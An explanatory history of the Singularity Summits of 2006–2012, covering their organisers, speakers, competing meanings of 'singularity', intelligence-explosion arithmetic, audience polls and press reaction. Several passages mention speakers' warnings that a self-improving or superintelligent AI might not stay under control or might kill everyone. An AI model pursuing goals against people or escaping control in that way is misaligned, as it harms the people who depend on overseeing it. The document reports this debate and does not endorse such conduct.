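# The Singularity Summits, 2006–2012: debates on stage about machine superintelligence

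## What was the Singularity Summit, and what did "singularity" mean there?

The Singularity Summit was a public conference on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. It took place every year from 2006 to 2012, in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York. Its speakers included inventors, AI researchers, philosophers, investors and several people who thought the idea was mistaken. "Singularity" there roughly meant a point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world so much that people can't forecast what follows. Speakers disagreed about what would cause it and why forecasting would fail, and a few used the word for something else.

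The main organiser was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded in 2000 to speed the arrival of advanced AI. Within a few years he came to think that such AI could be lethal, and from 2005, when the institute moved to Silicon Valley, its staff worked mainly on how to prevent that. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013, a few weeks after selling the summit to Singularity University.

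### Whose conference was it?

The first summit was a free one-day event at Stanford. The institute announced it jointly with Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, a degree programme on the relations between people and computers, in a press release that Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The program hosted the summit, and the institute was one of six co-sponsors. Two others were Clarium Capital, the hedge fund of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, and KurzweilAI.net, the website of the keynote speaker, Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil was an inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out the year before.

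People disagreed from the start about whose event this was. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* called the institute "the principal driving force". Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, replied that this was "partially accurate", but that the summit was a Stanford event that the Symbolic Systems Program had organised. The novelist Cory Doctorow, who spoke at the summit, called it "Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Summit at Stanford" on Boing Boing in 2007. Years later, the institute's archive page, MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, listed the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders and mentioned Stanford only as the location.

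The blogger was probably closest to the truth. Emerson had a reason to emphasize Stanford's role, since a university host gave the event a respectability that a six-year-old non-profit lacked. He and Thiel were also the moderators. The institute's role was clear the next year, when it held the second summit in San Francisco under its own name.

The institute feared the singularity, yet it held a conference named after it. A reader raised a similar question in the comments under the Fight Aging! post, quoting the institute's website, which still gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". People from the institute answered that some of the site was four or five years out of date and that they were not confident of a good outcome. They wanted to find out whether anyone could build a safe superintelligence, and for that they needed "contacts, awareness, legitimacy" and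 money to hire gifted researchers. A public conference with famous speakers was a sensible way to get all of these.

| Date | City | Venue | Best-known speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford | Stanford Memorial Auditorium | Ray Kurzweil, Douglas Hofstadter, Nick Bostrom, K. Eric Drexler, Bill McKibben |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | Palace of Fine Arts | Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro, Ray Kurzweil |
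| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | Montgomery Theater | Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil, John Horgan, Esther Dyson |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | 92nd Street Y | David Chalmers, Stephen Wolfram, Robin Hanson, Ray Kurzweil, Peter Thiel |
| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | Hyatt Regency | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Ray Kurzweil, James Randi |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | 92nd Street Y | Ray Kurzweil, Max Tegmark, Christof Koch, Peter Thiel, Ken Jennings |
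| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | Nob Hill Masonic Center | Daniel Kahneman, Steven Pinker, Temple Grandin, Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil |

Kurzweil is the only speaker in MIRI's index for all seven years. Yudkowsky appears in five.

### Three meanings of one word

On the first day of the 2007 summit, Yudkowsky gave a talk on what people meant by "singularity". In an essay published the same month, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these meanings into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

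He called Kurzweil's school *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that the next few decades will bring more change than the last few did, not about the same amount as people expect, because technology helps to produce more technology. Kurzweil calls this mechanism accelerating returns. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can use them to predict roughly when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil made such predictions and put dates in the 2006 press release.

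Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, represents the *event horizon* sense of "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce a greater-than-human intellect within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. Beyond that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He had already seen this problem in science fiction, where writers who tried to extrapolate carefully ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

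In Yudkowsky's strong version of this view, nobody can predict anything about a world that a superhuman mind is shaping, just as you cannot know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move unless you play as well as it does. The comparison does not support so broad a conclusion. A weak player cannot name Deep Blue's next move, but he can predict with great confidence that he will lose. You can predict the result without knowing the moves, at least when you know what the other side is trying to achieve.

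The idea of an *intelligence explosion* comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." In the paper's most famous argument, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

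Good's steps establish that a better designer exists, but not that improvement will run away. Yudkowsky's strong claim fills this gap with an idea from nuclear physics. Suppose that each improvement in intelligence leads on average to *k* further improvements of similar size. A single improvement then brings a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements. If *k* is 0.9, the series adds up to 10 and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the total keeps growing until it reaches some physical limit. The fiftieth round alone brings about 117 improvements. Yudkowsky held that *k* would exceed 1. Good's definition doesn't fix the value of *k*, so someone who accepts his whole argument can still believe that each redesign will be harder than the last.

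Suppose computer speed doubles every two years until 2040, when a laboratory builds a machine that is as good at designing chips as its own engineers. The three views lead to different forecasts of how much faster computers will be in 2060. On the accelerating-change view, doublings continue at the same pace, so after ten more of them computers will be about a thousand times faster. On the intelligence-explosion view, the machine designers run on the chips they design, so each doubling of speed halves the time the next one takes. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. All ten are over before 2044, and the speed of computers in 2060 depends on physics. Someone who strictly follows the event-horizon view gives no figure for 2060.

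That calculation assumes that only thinking takes time, but chip factories take years to build. Forethought's much later analysis, *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguishes feedback loops in AI software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays and the chip production loop the longest, so how abrupt an explosion would be depends partly on whether better software alone can sustain it.

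### Do the three need one another?

Yudkowsky told the 2007 audience that the schools "don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other". The quotation comes from *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey 2007), science journalist Ronald Bailey's coverage of the meeting for *Reason* magazine. One can test the claim by removing one school at a time.

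Neither Good's argument nor Vinge's horizon depends on accelerating change. Both require only one machine that designs better than its makers, and such a machine could emerge whether technology advances slowly or quickly.

The accelerating-change forecast may depend partly on the other two. Technology could in principle keep accelerating with human engineers in charge, but Vinge thought that without machine intelligence the hardware curves would level off, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. If he was right, anyone who extends the curve far into the future is implicitly assuming that machines will take over design work.

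The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also share the premise that technology will produce a mind smarter than ours. A listener who doubts this premise, perhaps because he agrees with the philosopher John Searle that running a program is not enough for a mind, would have to doubt both ideas. The two ideas support each other in the sense that an intelligence explosion would make the future harder to predict, but they are not separate evidence that either will happen.

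Yudkowsky was blunter about the strong claims, and on this point he was plainly right. He pointed out that anyone who extends today's trend in computing past the first superhuman AI and on to 2099 contradicts both of the other schools, since one holds that no such prediction is possible and the other that progress will have left the old curve by then. His own institute had a stake in this, because his research there would be pointless if the future after superintelligence were absolutely unpredictable. In a short spoken introduction from the same year, he described that research as an attempt to build an AI "and have some idea of what will happen as a result".

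The labels describe the claims better than they describe the men associated with them. Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word and treated the event horizon as its original sense. But Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection that John von Neumann, decades earlier, had spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history while discussing ever-accelerating technology. Vinge's paper also contains all three ideas. He bases his date for the Singularity on the trend in hardware, calls runaway growth in intelligence its essence, and concludes that what follows is unknowable.

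People at the summits continued to mix different meanings of "singularity". *Is the singularity near?*, an attendee's account from Science and Reason, quotes the 2006 programme, in which the organisers defined the singularity as an "event horizon" that depends on superintelligence. That day's keynote speaker defined it as a period of very rapid technological change. In 2007 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who spoke just before Yudkowsky, proposed a gradual spread of computing through society, "a period, not an event". In *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, Corwin (2007), a careful listener who heard both talks, described Yudkowsky's first school as the idea that futurism is "linear", which is close to the opposite of what it holds. Her impression was that most people there meant the moment when an AI overtakes human intelligence in some important way.

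### Terms and camps

A few other terms came up at nearly every meeting. *Superintelligence*, as defined in the 2006 programme, is an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, including social skill and general wisdom. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a machine with the broad abilities of a person. It contrasts with narrow AI, such as a chess program or the robot car that the Stanford researcher Sebastian Thrun described in 2006. The term can also cover a machine with a child's abilities. According to Bailey, Sam Adams's Joshua Blue project at IBM aimed to build an AGI with the capabilities of a three-year-old.

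*Whole brain emulation*, or uploading, means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software. A program that models brains in general does not qualify, however large.

*Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence designed so that its goals are good for people and stay that way. He often described a space of all possible minds in which humans, who share one brain design, occupy a small dot, and "AI" refers to everything outside it. The special term is needed because, in this picture, nobody can assume that a machine's goals will match people's. Salamon borrowed the picture in a 2009 talk and said that talking about AI in general is like talking about foods that aren't pineapples.

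Kurzweil led the speakers who expected people to merge with machines, adding so much machine intelligence to themselves that the superintelligences would, in effect, be us. AGI builders, including Ben Goertzel of Novamente and Peter Voss of Adaptive A.I., described the machines they were trying to make. Others, including Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, warned of catastrophe. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) contains Omohundro's argument about how a self-improving AI would behave. Sceptics of the whole forecast included Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, who doubted that progress in general was speeding up, and the journalist John Horgan, who later wrote in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he found Yudkowsky's beliefs preposterous. Fewer speakers advocated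 restraint. One was Charles Harper of the Templeton Foundation, who argued that science creates new powers faster than cultures learn to restrain them.

Several speakers belong in two of these camps. Yudkowsky warned about superintelligence but also hoped to build one. Vinge listed human extinction as a possible outcome, and in the same paper recommended closer teamwork between people and computers as an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. According to the abstract of *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), James Hughes, a sociologist who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told the 2007 meeting that self-willed machine minds were very likely within fifty years, and wanted safeguards in place before they came. In Bailey's account, he also suggested that governments might treat such machines like nuclear weapons and let nobody else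 own them.

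## Who spoke, who listened, and how much was real debate?

The camps disagreed widely, but the organisers seldom put two opponents on stage to argue. Of the 148 entries in MIRI's index of the seven summits, 128 are talks, 14 are panels, interviews or question sessions, four are introductions, and two are labelled "debate".

### What was on the programme

| Year | All entries | Talks | Panels, interviews, Q&As | Billed debates | Talks with titles on AI danger or friendliness (generous count) |
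|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 1 (4) |
| 2007 | 25 | 19 | 5 | 0 | 3 (5) |
| 2008 | 15 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 (1) |
| 2009 | 31 | 26 | 4 | 0 | 1 (3) |
| 2010 | 21 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 (1) |
| 2011 | 24 | 23 | 0 | 1 | 1 (2) |
| 2012 | 17 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 (1) |
| Total | 148 | 128 | 14 | 2 | 8 (17) |

Each entry counts once, even if several people share it, and introductions appear only under "all entries". The last column counts talks whose titles mention machine intelligence or the singularity together with a word for risk or good behaviour, such as "peril", "friendly", "beneficial", "positive" or "laws". Eight talks qualify. Nick Bostrom gave one in 2006, J. Storrs Hall, Ben Goertzel and Yudkowsky gave one each in 2007, and Goertzel gave another in 2009. The last three summits had one each, by the roboticist David Hanson, by Yudkowsky, and by Luke Muehlhauser, who was running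 the institute by 2012. The generous count adds nine titles that only hint at the subject, such as Doctorow's "Singularity or Dark Age?" Even with those included, only 13 percent of the talks had a title about the problem the institute existed to solve.

Counting titles measures how the organisers advertised the programme, and probably understates how often speakers raised the danger. Omohundro's 2007 talk, "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence", fails the test by its title, but it was among the gravest warnings that anyone gave at a summit. Anna Salamon of the institute opened the 2009 meeting with "Shaping the intelligence explosion". Stuart Fox of Popular Science, whose report Andy Ross excerpts in *Singularity Summit 2009*, heard her argue that AI greater than our own was inevitable and dangerous.

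The index is also incomplete. Another list, *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, covers 2006 to 2011 and includes a 2010 debate between the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski and the cell biologist Dennis Bray that MIRI leaves out. Both lists omit a 2009 talk by Ned Seeman on DNA as a building material, though several audience members wrote about it. The Sejnowski debate brings the total to three. Judging by their titles, the three debates were about the singularity in general, whether people would soon emulate biological systems realistically, and the economist Tyler Cowen's idea of a "Great Stagnation". None was titled as a debate about whether superintelligent machines would be dangerous.

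The mismatch between the institute's purpose and its programme was greatest in 2008. The meeting was subtitled "Opportunity, Risk, Leadership", and Yudkowsky's advance notice, *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), named 21 speakers. Four of them are missing from the index: Yudkowsky, Thiel, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the robotics researcher Ruzena Bajcsy. Goertzel, then the institute's director of research, did speak. David Wood reported in *The Singularity will go mainstream* (2008) that Goertzel described a staircase of uses for his OpenCog software, starting with teaching virtual dogs to dance. The talk with the title closest to the subject of danger was by Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, who spoke about robots and unemployment.

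Nearly every talk title in 2006 concerned superintelligence or accelerating technology, but later programmes ranged much further. By 2010 there were talks on a mouse that regenerates, on animal intelligence, and on whether scientific consensus exists, the last by the magician James Randi. The 2011 meeting covered regenerative medicine, longevity and economic stagnation, and the 2012 meeting covered personal genomics, health data, viruses and the history of violence. A wide programme can bring in people who would never pay to hear about AI risk, but it also makes debate harder, because a speaker on tissue regeneration and a speaker on Friendly AI have little to disagree about. Ari Schulman, who reported live on the 2009 summit for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal critical of transhumanism, wrote that many speakers seemed to be giving talks from elsewhere with a few remarks about the singularity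 added at the beginning and end.

### Lectures, panels and the last word

The 2007 summit gave opponents their best chance to argue. Two or three people spoke in turn and then shared a panel. Omohundro shared one with Peter Voss, who had just told the audience how much AI could do for people, including helping them make better moral choices. Kurzweil, appearing by video link, answered Norvig's doubts about whether progress was accelerating. *Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), an attendee's account, concludes that there was no consensus on when a singularity would happen, whether it would help or destroy people, or whether it would happen at all.

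The organisers then moved towards more and shorter talks. Yudkowsky wrote before the 2008 meeting that he was "intrigued by that format". The 2009 index lists 26 talks over two days. Razib Khan, a genetics blogger at Discover magazine, wrote in *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) that talks usually lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and thought the physicist Michael Nielsen had used his time superbly. Schulman thought most talks were too short for more than an overview, and that speakers still filled them with more detail than listeners could absorb. The days were also long. One blogger had never before sat through ten hours of lectures in a day, and found the room still almost full at seven in the evening (*The Singularity Summit 2010 (day 1)*, 2010).

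There was some time for questions. After Nielsen's 2009 talk on quantum computing, the consciousness researcher Stuart Hameroff questioned him so aggressively that Khan thought Nielsen drew out one answer to avoid another round. But in a retrospective quoted at length in the blog post *Singularity Summit Postscript*, Schulman said that attendees repeatedly told him they wanted more contact with the speakers, and that many were frustrated because they could not ask anything.

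Kurzweil had more chances to reply than anyone else. In 2006 he spoke first and returned after all the others for a "follow up". In 2007 the programme ended with a dialogue between him and three other speakers. On the first evening in 2009 he gave no formal talk and instead commented on the day's speakers from a pad of paper. Schulman compared him to a king who comes down after the play to give his judgment. Kurzweil disagreed with much of what the philosopher David Chalmers had said about brain emulation. According to The New Atlantis, he overran by twenty minutes, and nobody else that day ran over.

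The next morning Kurzweil spoke on "Critics of the Singularity". Kris Notaro, a sympathetic reporter, wrote in *Singularity Summit Coverage* (2009) that Kurzweil attributed to one critic, John Horgan, the view that simulating a brain would take trillions of lines of code, and answered that DNA and the cortex contain massive redundancy. The reply may well be a good one, but Horgan could not answer it because he was not on that year's programme.

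In 2008 Kurzweil faced an opponent. That spring IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of an engineers' association, had introduced a special report by complaining that the singularity debate was "too rarely a real argument". Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008) reprinted the line. Five months later Spectrum's executive editor, Glenn Zorpette, joined Kurzweil and Horgan on stage. Horgan listed fields where progress had been flat, including nuclear fusion, gene therapy and the treatment of mental illness. Kurzweil agreed that not every technology grows exponentially and limited his claim to those that become information sciences, which in his view now included medicine. The exchange worked as a debate should, because Horgan's counterexamples led Kurzweil to tell the audience which version of his claim he would defend.

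The 2009 panel of Thiel, Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who wants to end ageing, produced almost no dispute despite its promising line-up. It is listed in the index as "Changing the world", and The New Atlantis described it as a discussion "on no particular topic". Michael Vassar, the institute's president, began by asking each man when he had realised that he wanted to change the world. De Grey said that as a boy he had wanted to be a great pianist, until he saw that he would only be one more pianist. Yudkowsky said that once he knew there was a problem, it had never occurred to him not to save the world. Vassar then asked what they would be doing if they were not working on the singularity. Thiel said he would have studied competition, and Yudkowsky said he would have studied human rationality.

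The panellists disagreed once, about how to treat their opponents. De Grey thought it important to embarrass people who defend ageing, so that they realise how wrong they are. Thiel preferred to explain himself patiently, since people may have deep-seated reasons for their beliefs. Khan, who liked the summit far more than Schulman did, remembered the panel mainly as funny.

Yet the three had set out conflicting priorities in their talks that same afternoon. Thiel feared that the singularity would come too late, while Yudkowsky believed that a careless one would be lethal. De Grey claimed that defeating ageing would be a bigger change than the singularity. Khan thought this claim was meant to provoke the audience, and noted that few people responded. A moderator could have drawn out these disagreements by asking how to divide a fixed sum of money between their three causes.

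Another 2009 panel, on the future of scientific method, had more friction, though mostly between a panellist and the moderator. James Jorasch asked whether scientists should stop doing science and work on AI instead. Nielsen replied that most of them lacked the skills. Jorasch proposed retraining them, and according to The New Atlantis, the audience applauded rapturously. When Jorasch wondered whether a sleep-tracking app was turning him into a robot, the economist Robin Hanson answered, "That's called civilization." Jorasch also worried that scientists wasted effort by duplicating one another's work, but Hanson maintained that the existing system works.

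The choice of speakers limited debate as well. Three days before the first summit, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2006) complained in a message, *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, that, judging by the speakers' statements on the website, none of them would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He thought Bostrom might raise the subject but had never written about it. Kurzweil favoured regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology but doubted that rules could hold back a greater intelligence. Yudkowsky was clear about the dangers and, in Hibbard's opinion, equally clear about his contempt for regulation. The environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies altogether. Hibbard wondered why the organisers had left out James Hughes, the obvious advocate, and also suggested the Dalai Lama.

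If Hibbard read the statements correctly, the programme included people who wanted to build superintelligence and one who wanted to forbid it, but left out anyone who favoured regulating it, as governments do with most dangerous technologies. Hughes spoke the following year and did discuss state control, but it is unclear whether Hibbard's complaint had anything to do with the invitation.

### Who came, and what they feared

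Most of the attendance figures are estimates, and they conflict. In 2006, when admission was free, Kurzweil's publicist wrote that more than 1,800 seats were full and another 1,000 people were on the waiting list. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quoted her post. A publicist has an incentive to round up, but the hall did have about that many seats.

Estimates of the 2007 audience range from about 600 to about 1,000. Bailey put it at "600 or so". Tom Abate (2007) expected more than 700 in his San Francisco Chronicle preview, *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*. Ticket sales suggest about 1,000, because a commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 notice gave the ticket income as $50,000 and a ticket cost $50. Both the lowest and highest figures could be right if several hundred buyers stayed at home or came for only part of the weekend. For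 2009, Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?* gives about 900, and two other reports give more than 800. A blogger who sat through ten hours of lectures in 2010 counted 600 people. MIRI's later claim that the event "regularly attracts over 800" matches the 2009 reports but is higher than the 2010 count and Bailey's estimate for 2007.

Ticket prices rose quickly. Tyler Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, explained that the institute had kept the ticket at $50, including two lunches and a reception, to attract a large audience, and that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars. Two years later, Courtney Boyd Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, reported for Forbes that a weekend ticket cost $498. Yudkowsky had said that the summit charged more in 2008 because the earlier summits had succeeded in the media but not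 in fundraising.

Most of the audience worked with technology in some way. Khan thought the largest group in 2009 was technically minded people who did not specialize in the subjects of the talks, with substantial minorities of specialists and of people with no technical background. Myers had lunch with two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London for the weekend because, they said, the singularity was vital to their long-term investments. When Brad Templeton, an internet-rights campaigner, promised that robot cars would prevent crashes, an insurance agent in the audience asked what would happen to collision insurance. Schulman, writing in The New Atlantis, described talking over lunch with a British cabin maker who lived on Long Island. The speakers were less varied in at least one way, since Salamon is the only woman in the 2009 index.

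Khan went mostly to socialise, and he judged from the crowd around the coffee that many others did too. Some attendees told Schulman they had previously known of other singularitarians only through the internet. They gathered around the famous speakers during breaks, and he heard several ask one another where "Ray" was.

The audience's beliefs are harder to establish, but speakers twice asked for a show of hands in 2009. One of them, Itamar Arel, an engineer from the University of Tennessee, argued that AGI might be about ten years away and asked who agreed. Khan reports that most of the audience did not.

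Thiel held the other vote at the start of his talk, asking the audience which of seven futures worried them most. Bailey estimated the results for Reason from the show of hands. A singularity that takes too long to happen and terrorism with an engineered disease each got about 30 percent. A war between Israel and Iran that turns nuclear and spreads around the world got 25 percent, and a one-world totalitarian state got 10. Runaway global warming, nanotechnology that devours all organic matter, and a singularity in which robots kill everyone each got 5 percent.

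These numbers add up to 110 percent. Either some people raised their hands more than once or Bailey's guesses were a little high, so differences of a few points aren't reliable. The question's wording is also uncertain. Bailey recalled a question about worry, while Notaro recalled one about which threat was greatest and most likely. Someone who thought killer robots were terrible but remote could vote for them under Bailey's wording but not Notaro's.

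The large differences hold despite these problems. About six times as many people feared that the singularity would come too late as feared killer robots. Notaro feared a delay himself, and he stressed that he was serious when he raised his hand, because he thought an explosion of intelligence could solve most of the world's problems. On a count of 900 people, around 45 voted for killer robots, even though the Singularity Institute had assembled the audience and Salamon had warned it the day before. By Notaro's account, even Kurzweil had said that morning that unfriendly AI was the biggest threat to humanity.

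Despite this result, most of the audience knew the hostile-machine scenario well but worried more about other things. Olivia Koski (2009), in *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone*, describes hearing casual references throughout the weekend to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

### Converts, critics and the comparison with religion

Reporters described the summits very differently, depending a good deal on what they had come to find. A 2007 Associated Press story, reproduced in the blog post *I think I saw this movie* (2007), introduced the subject with black holes and futurists. It included a warning from AI researchers that the time had come to develop ethical guidelines. It also quoted Rodney Brooks as saying that "we and our world won't be us anymore", which makes him sound as if he expected sudden change, though his talk had argued for gradual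 change. China Daily's website ran only the first three paragraphs, as *Fear the machine* (2007), leaving out both the warning and Brooks.

Bailey covered two summits for Reason, a libertarian magazine, and was the most useful of the reporters because he set out what the speakers argued and then said where he disagreed. He answered Harper's case for restraint by arguing that people had become richer, freer and less violent as technology advanced. But he ended up taking the institute's side, concluding in 2007 that nobody could permanently stop people from building AI in secret, so everyone should support the institute's attempt to build a friendly one first.

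David Wood, a British technology executive, went home from San Jose in 2008 convinced that the singularity would soon be a mainstream subject. He imagined that within a few years investors would reject a business plan that didn't mention it. He added that whether the singularity would happen was a slightly different question. His account shows what persuades people at such an event. Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, explained how chips would keep improving until at least 2020, and Dharmendra Modha of IBM described brain simulations on a supercomputer. Wood had sometimes found Kurzweil prone to overstatement, but this time heard him speak "with clarity and restraint".

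Wendy Grossman (2008), in *Will machines outsmart man?*, covered the same day for the Guardian and was less enthusiastic. Both she and Wood described Modha's talk. Wood wrote that IBM had simulated an entire rat brain at a tenth of its natural speed. Grossman reported a "rat-scale" model of the cortex with 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses, and added that Modha did not claim to have made a rat brain. He called any simulation a kind of cartoon. Wood's version sounds more impressive because it omits that caveat. Grossman also thought the speakers had neglected some history. People had long been predicting that AI was about twenty years away, and John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, dismissed the singularity as "nonsense".

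Coverage of the 2009 New York meeting mixed curiosity with mockery. In Forbes, Myers wrote of "cargo-cult enthusiasm" and cited a sceptic who had not attended, Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley. Rabkin said that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity. His remark suggests how far the speakers were from ordinary computer science at the time, though it is little evidence of whether they were right. In National Review, John Derbyshire wrote that the singularity would be easier to believe in if someone could write an operating system that closed a faulty program in under five minutes.

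Schulman was the most hostile of the regular reporters. He found Yudkowsky condescending and Kurzweil rambling, and skipped some talks to keep his sanity. But he judged Chalmers's talk by far the best of its day because it directly addressed whether a singularity would happen at all. By 2010 the tone had softened in at least one newspaper. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* compared the opening reception to an old Viennese coffee house and remarked that people once seen as fantasists had become credible experts.

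Several reporters compared the summit with a religious movement. Grossman wrote that it had "the feel" of one, and repeated the joke that the singularity is "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to some Christians' belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. Fox called Kurzweil a prophet who "shored up the faithful", and mentioned a standing ovation. Schulman saw a few people try to start one and fail, though he and Fox may have been describing different appearances. *Singularity Stole My ATM Card*, a Science 2.0 article by a writer who had attended a summit, described "a culture of believers" who picked out the data that suited them, particularly about ageing.

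Grossman made the comparison because, if a superhuman intelligence can cure every illness, anyone still alive when it arrives may never have to die. She suspected that the speakers' forecasts suited their hopes of living to see it. Their ages only partly support her. Vinge was 64 and would be 86 at his date of 2030. Kurzweil was 60 and preferred 2045, when he would be 97. Rattner was 59 and said only that it would come before 2050, when he would be 101. People who invent a date for their own comfort would presumably choose an earlier one. Kurzweil is the exception, since he took 250 supplements a day and believed that some could reverse ageing.

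She also suggested that the forecast might be an unfalsifiable matter of faith. That is true of the claim that enough doublings of computer power will some day close the gap with human intelligence, because it sets no deadline. But forecasts with dates can be proved wrong. Kurzweil said in 2006 that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Vinge repeated in San Jose that the singularity would come by 2030, barring major disasters.

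In 2008, Horgan accused advocates, to Kurzweil's face, of using "rhetoric that is more appropriate to religion than science" and of damaging the standing of science when it badly needed public support. By Wood's account, Kurzweil answered with growth curves that he had extended from 2002 to 2007. This didn't address the complaint about rhetoric, but it was more relevant to the question that brought people there, because the language of a forecast doesn't show whether it is correct.

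Schulman gave a better reply. When a reader of his live coverage wrote that the singularity and the Rapture were pretty much the same, he agreed that they were alike but pointed out that transhumanists want to bring about the singularity themselves. That difference matters, perhaps more than he intended, because people could build it badly, and the institute existed because of that possibility.

The audience behaved only partly like a congregation. People crowded around Kurzweil and cheered the idea of retraining scientists to work on AI. But they also voted down Arel's ten-year forecast, and to Schulman they seemed uncomfortable with Yudkowsky, who received very scattered applause. A disappointed blogger quoted by Fight Aging! wrote that the loudest applause in 2006 went to the speakers with "the most reactionary views".

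Schulman called it a "movement", which fits better. He thought the organisers had borrowed the format of an academic conference for a group that was neither a business nor a discipline and had come to discuss a shared undertaking. He suggested running future summits more like seminars, with more discussion. The blogger who quoted him, a supporter of the cause, thought the organisers should instead learn from political rallies and revival meetings.

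## Would machines surpass people soon, or at all?

Few speakers at the summits seem to have argued that machines could never match people. They disagreed about how long it would take and whether anyone could know. Kurzweil was the most confident about both, and many of the other speakers' challenges are easiest to understand as replies to his argument from accelerating returns.

### Accelerating returns, step by step

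According to Notaro, Kurzweil told the 2009 audience that people forecast by extending the present pace of change because the human brain thinks linearly. He argued that information technology instead improves exponentially, because each year's gain grows with the level engineers have already reached.

His favourite example was the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA in 15 years. At its initial speed the work would have taken thousands of years, and after seven years the researchers had finished only 1 percent. Yet they finished on schedule, as Grossman reported from the 2008 summit. At a constant rate of 1 percent every seven years, the project would take 700 years. But if the total doubles every year after the first 1 percent, it goes to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 percent, and passes 100 in the seventh year of doubling, year 14 of the project.

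Kurzweil accepted that exponential growth eventually runs out of resources, but he argued that when one way of building computers reaches its limit, engineers move to another. Moore's law, for example, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate, every 18 months in Grossman's account. Justin Rattner of Intel said at the 2008 summit that the law had, in a sense, "ended last year" for the standard silicon-gate transistor, and that Intel's engineers had kept up the pace by remaking the transistor from new materials. For the years after 2020, the company was looking at photonics and at quantum effects such as spin. Past replacements like this are a reason to expect another, though each depends on somebody finding it in time.

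In a talk on the website Edge, Kurzweil estimated that a human brain does 20 million billion calculations a second. According to Bailey, Kurzweil predicted at the 2007 summit that within 15 years a $1,000 laptop would have enough power to simulate a human brain.

A short calculation shows what that prediction required. Suppose that a $1,000 laptop in 2007 does 20 billion calculations a second, which is a fair round figure. It falls short of Kurzweil's brain by a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The wait is the number of doublings multiplied by the time each one takes:

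| Time per doubling | Wait for 20 doublings | Laptop matches the brain in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 30 years | 2037 |
| 12 months | 20 years | 2027 |
| 9 months | 15 years | 2022 |

To meet Kurzweil's date, laptops had to improve about twice as fast as Moore's law. A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's capacity would shift the date about as much as a modest error in the rate of progress. In IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report, John Horgan quoted the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who suspected that the brain also computes through genetic and hormonal processes, and that its total power might be many orders of magnitude greater than the singularity's advocates supposed. If it were a thousand times greater, laptops would need ten more doublings, which would take 10 years at one doubling a year or 15 years at Moore's pace.

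### The missing program

Even if a laptop as powerful as a brain arrived on schedule, it would need the right program to be as intelligent as a person. Kurzweil's argument therefore also depended on somebody knowing how to write that program.

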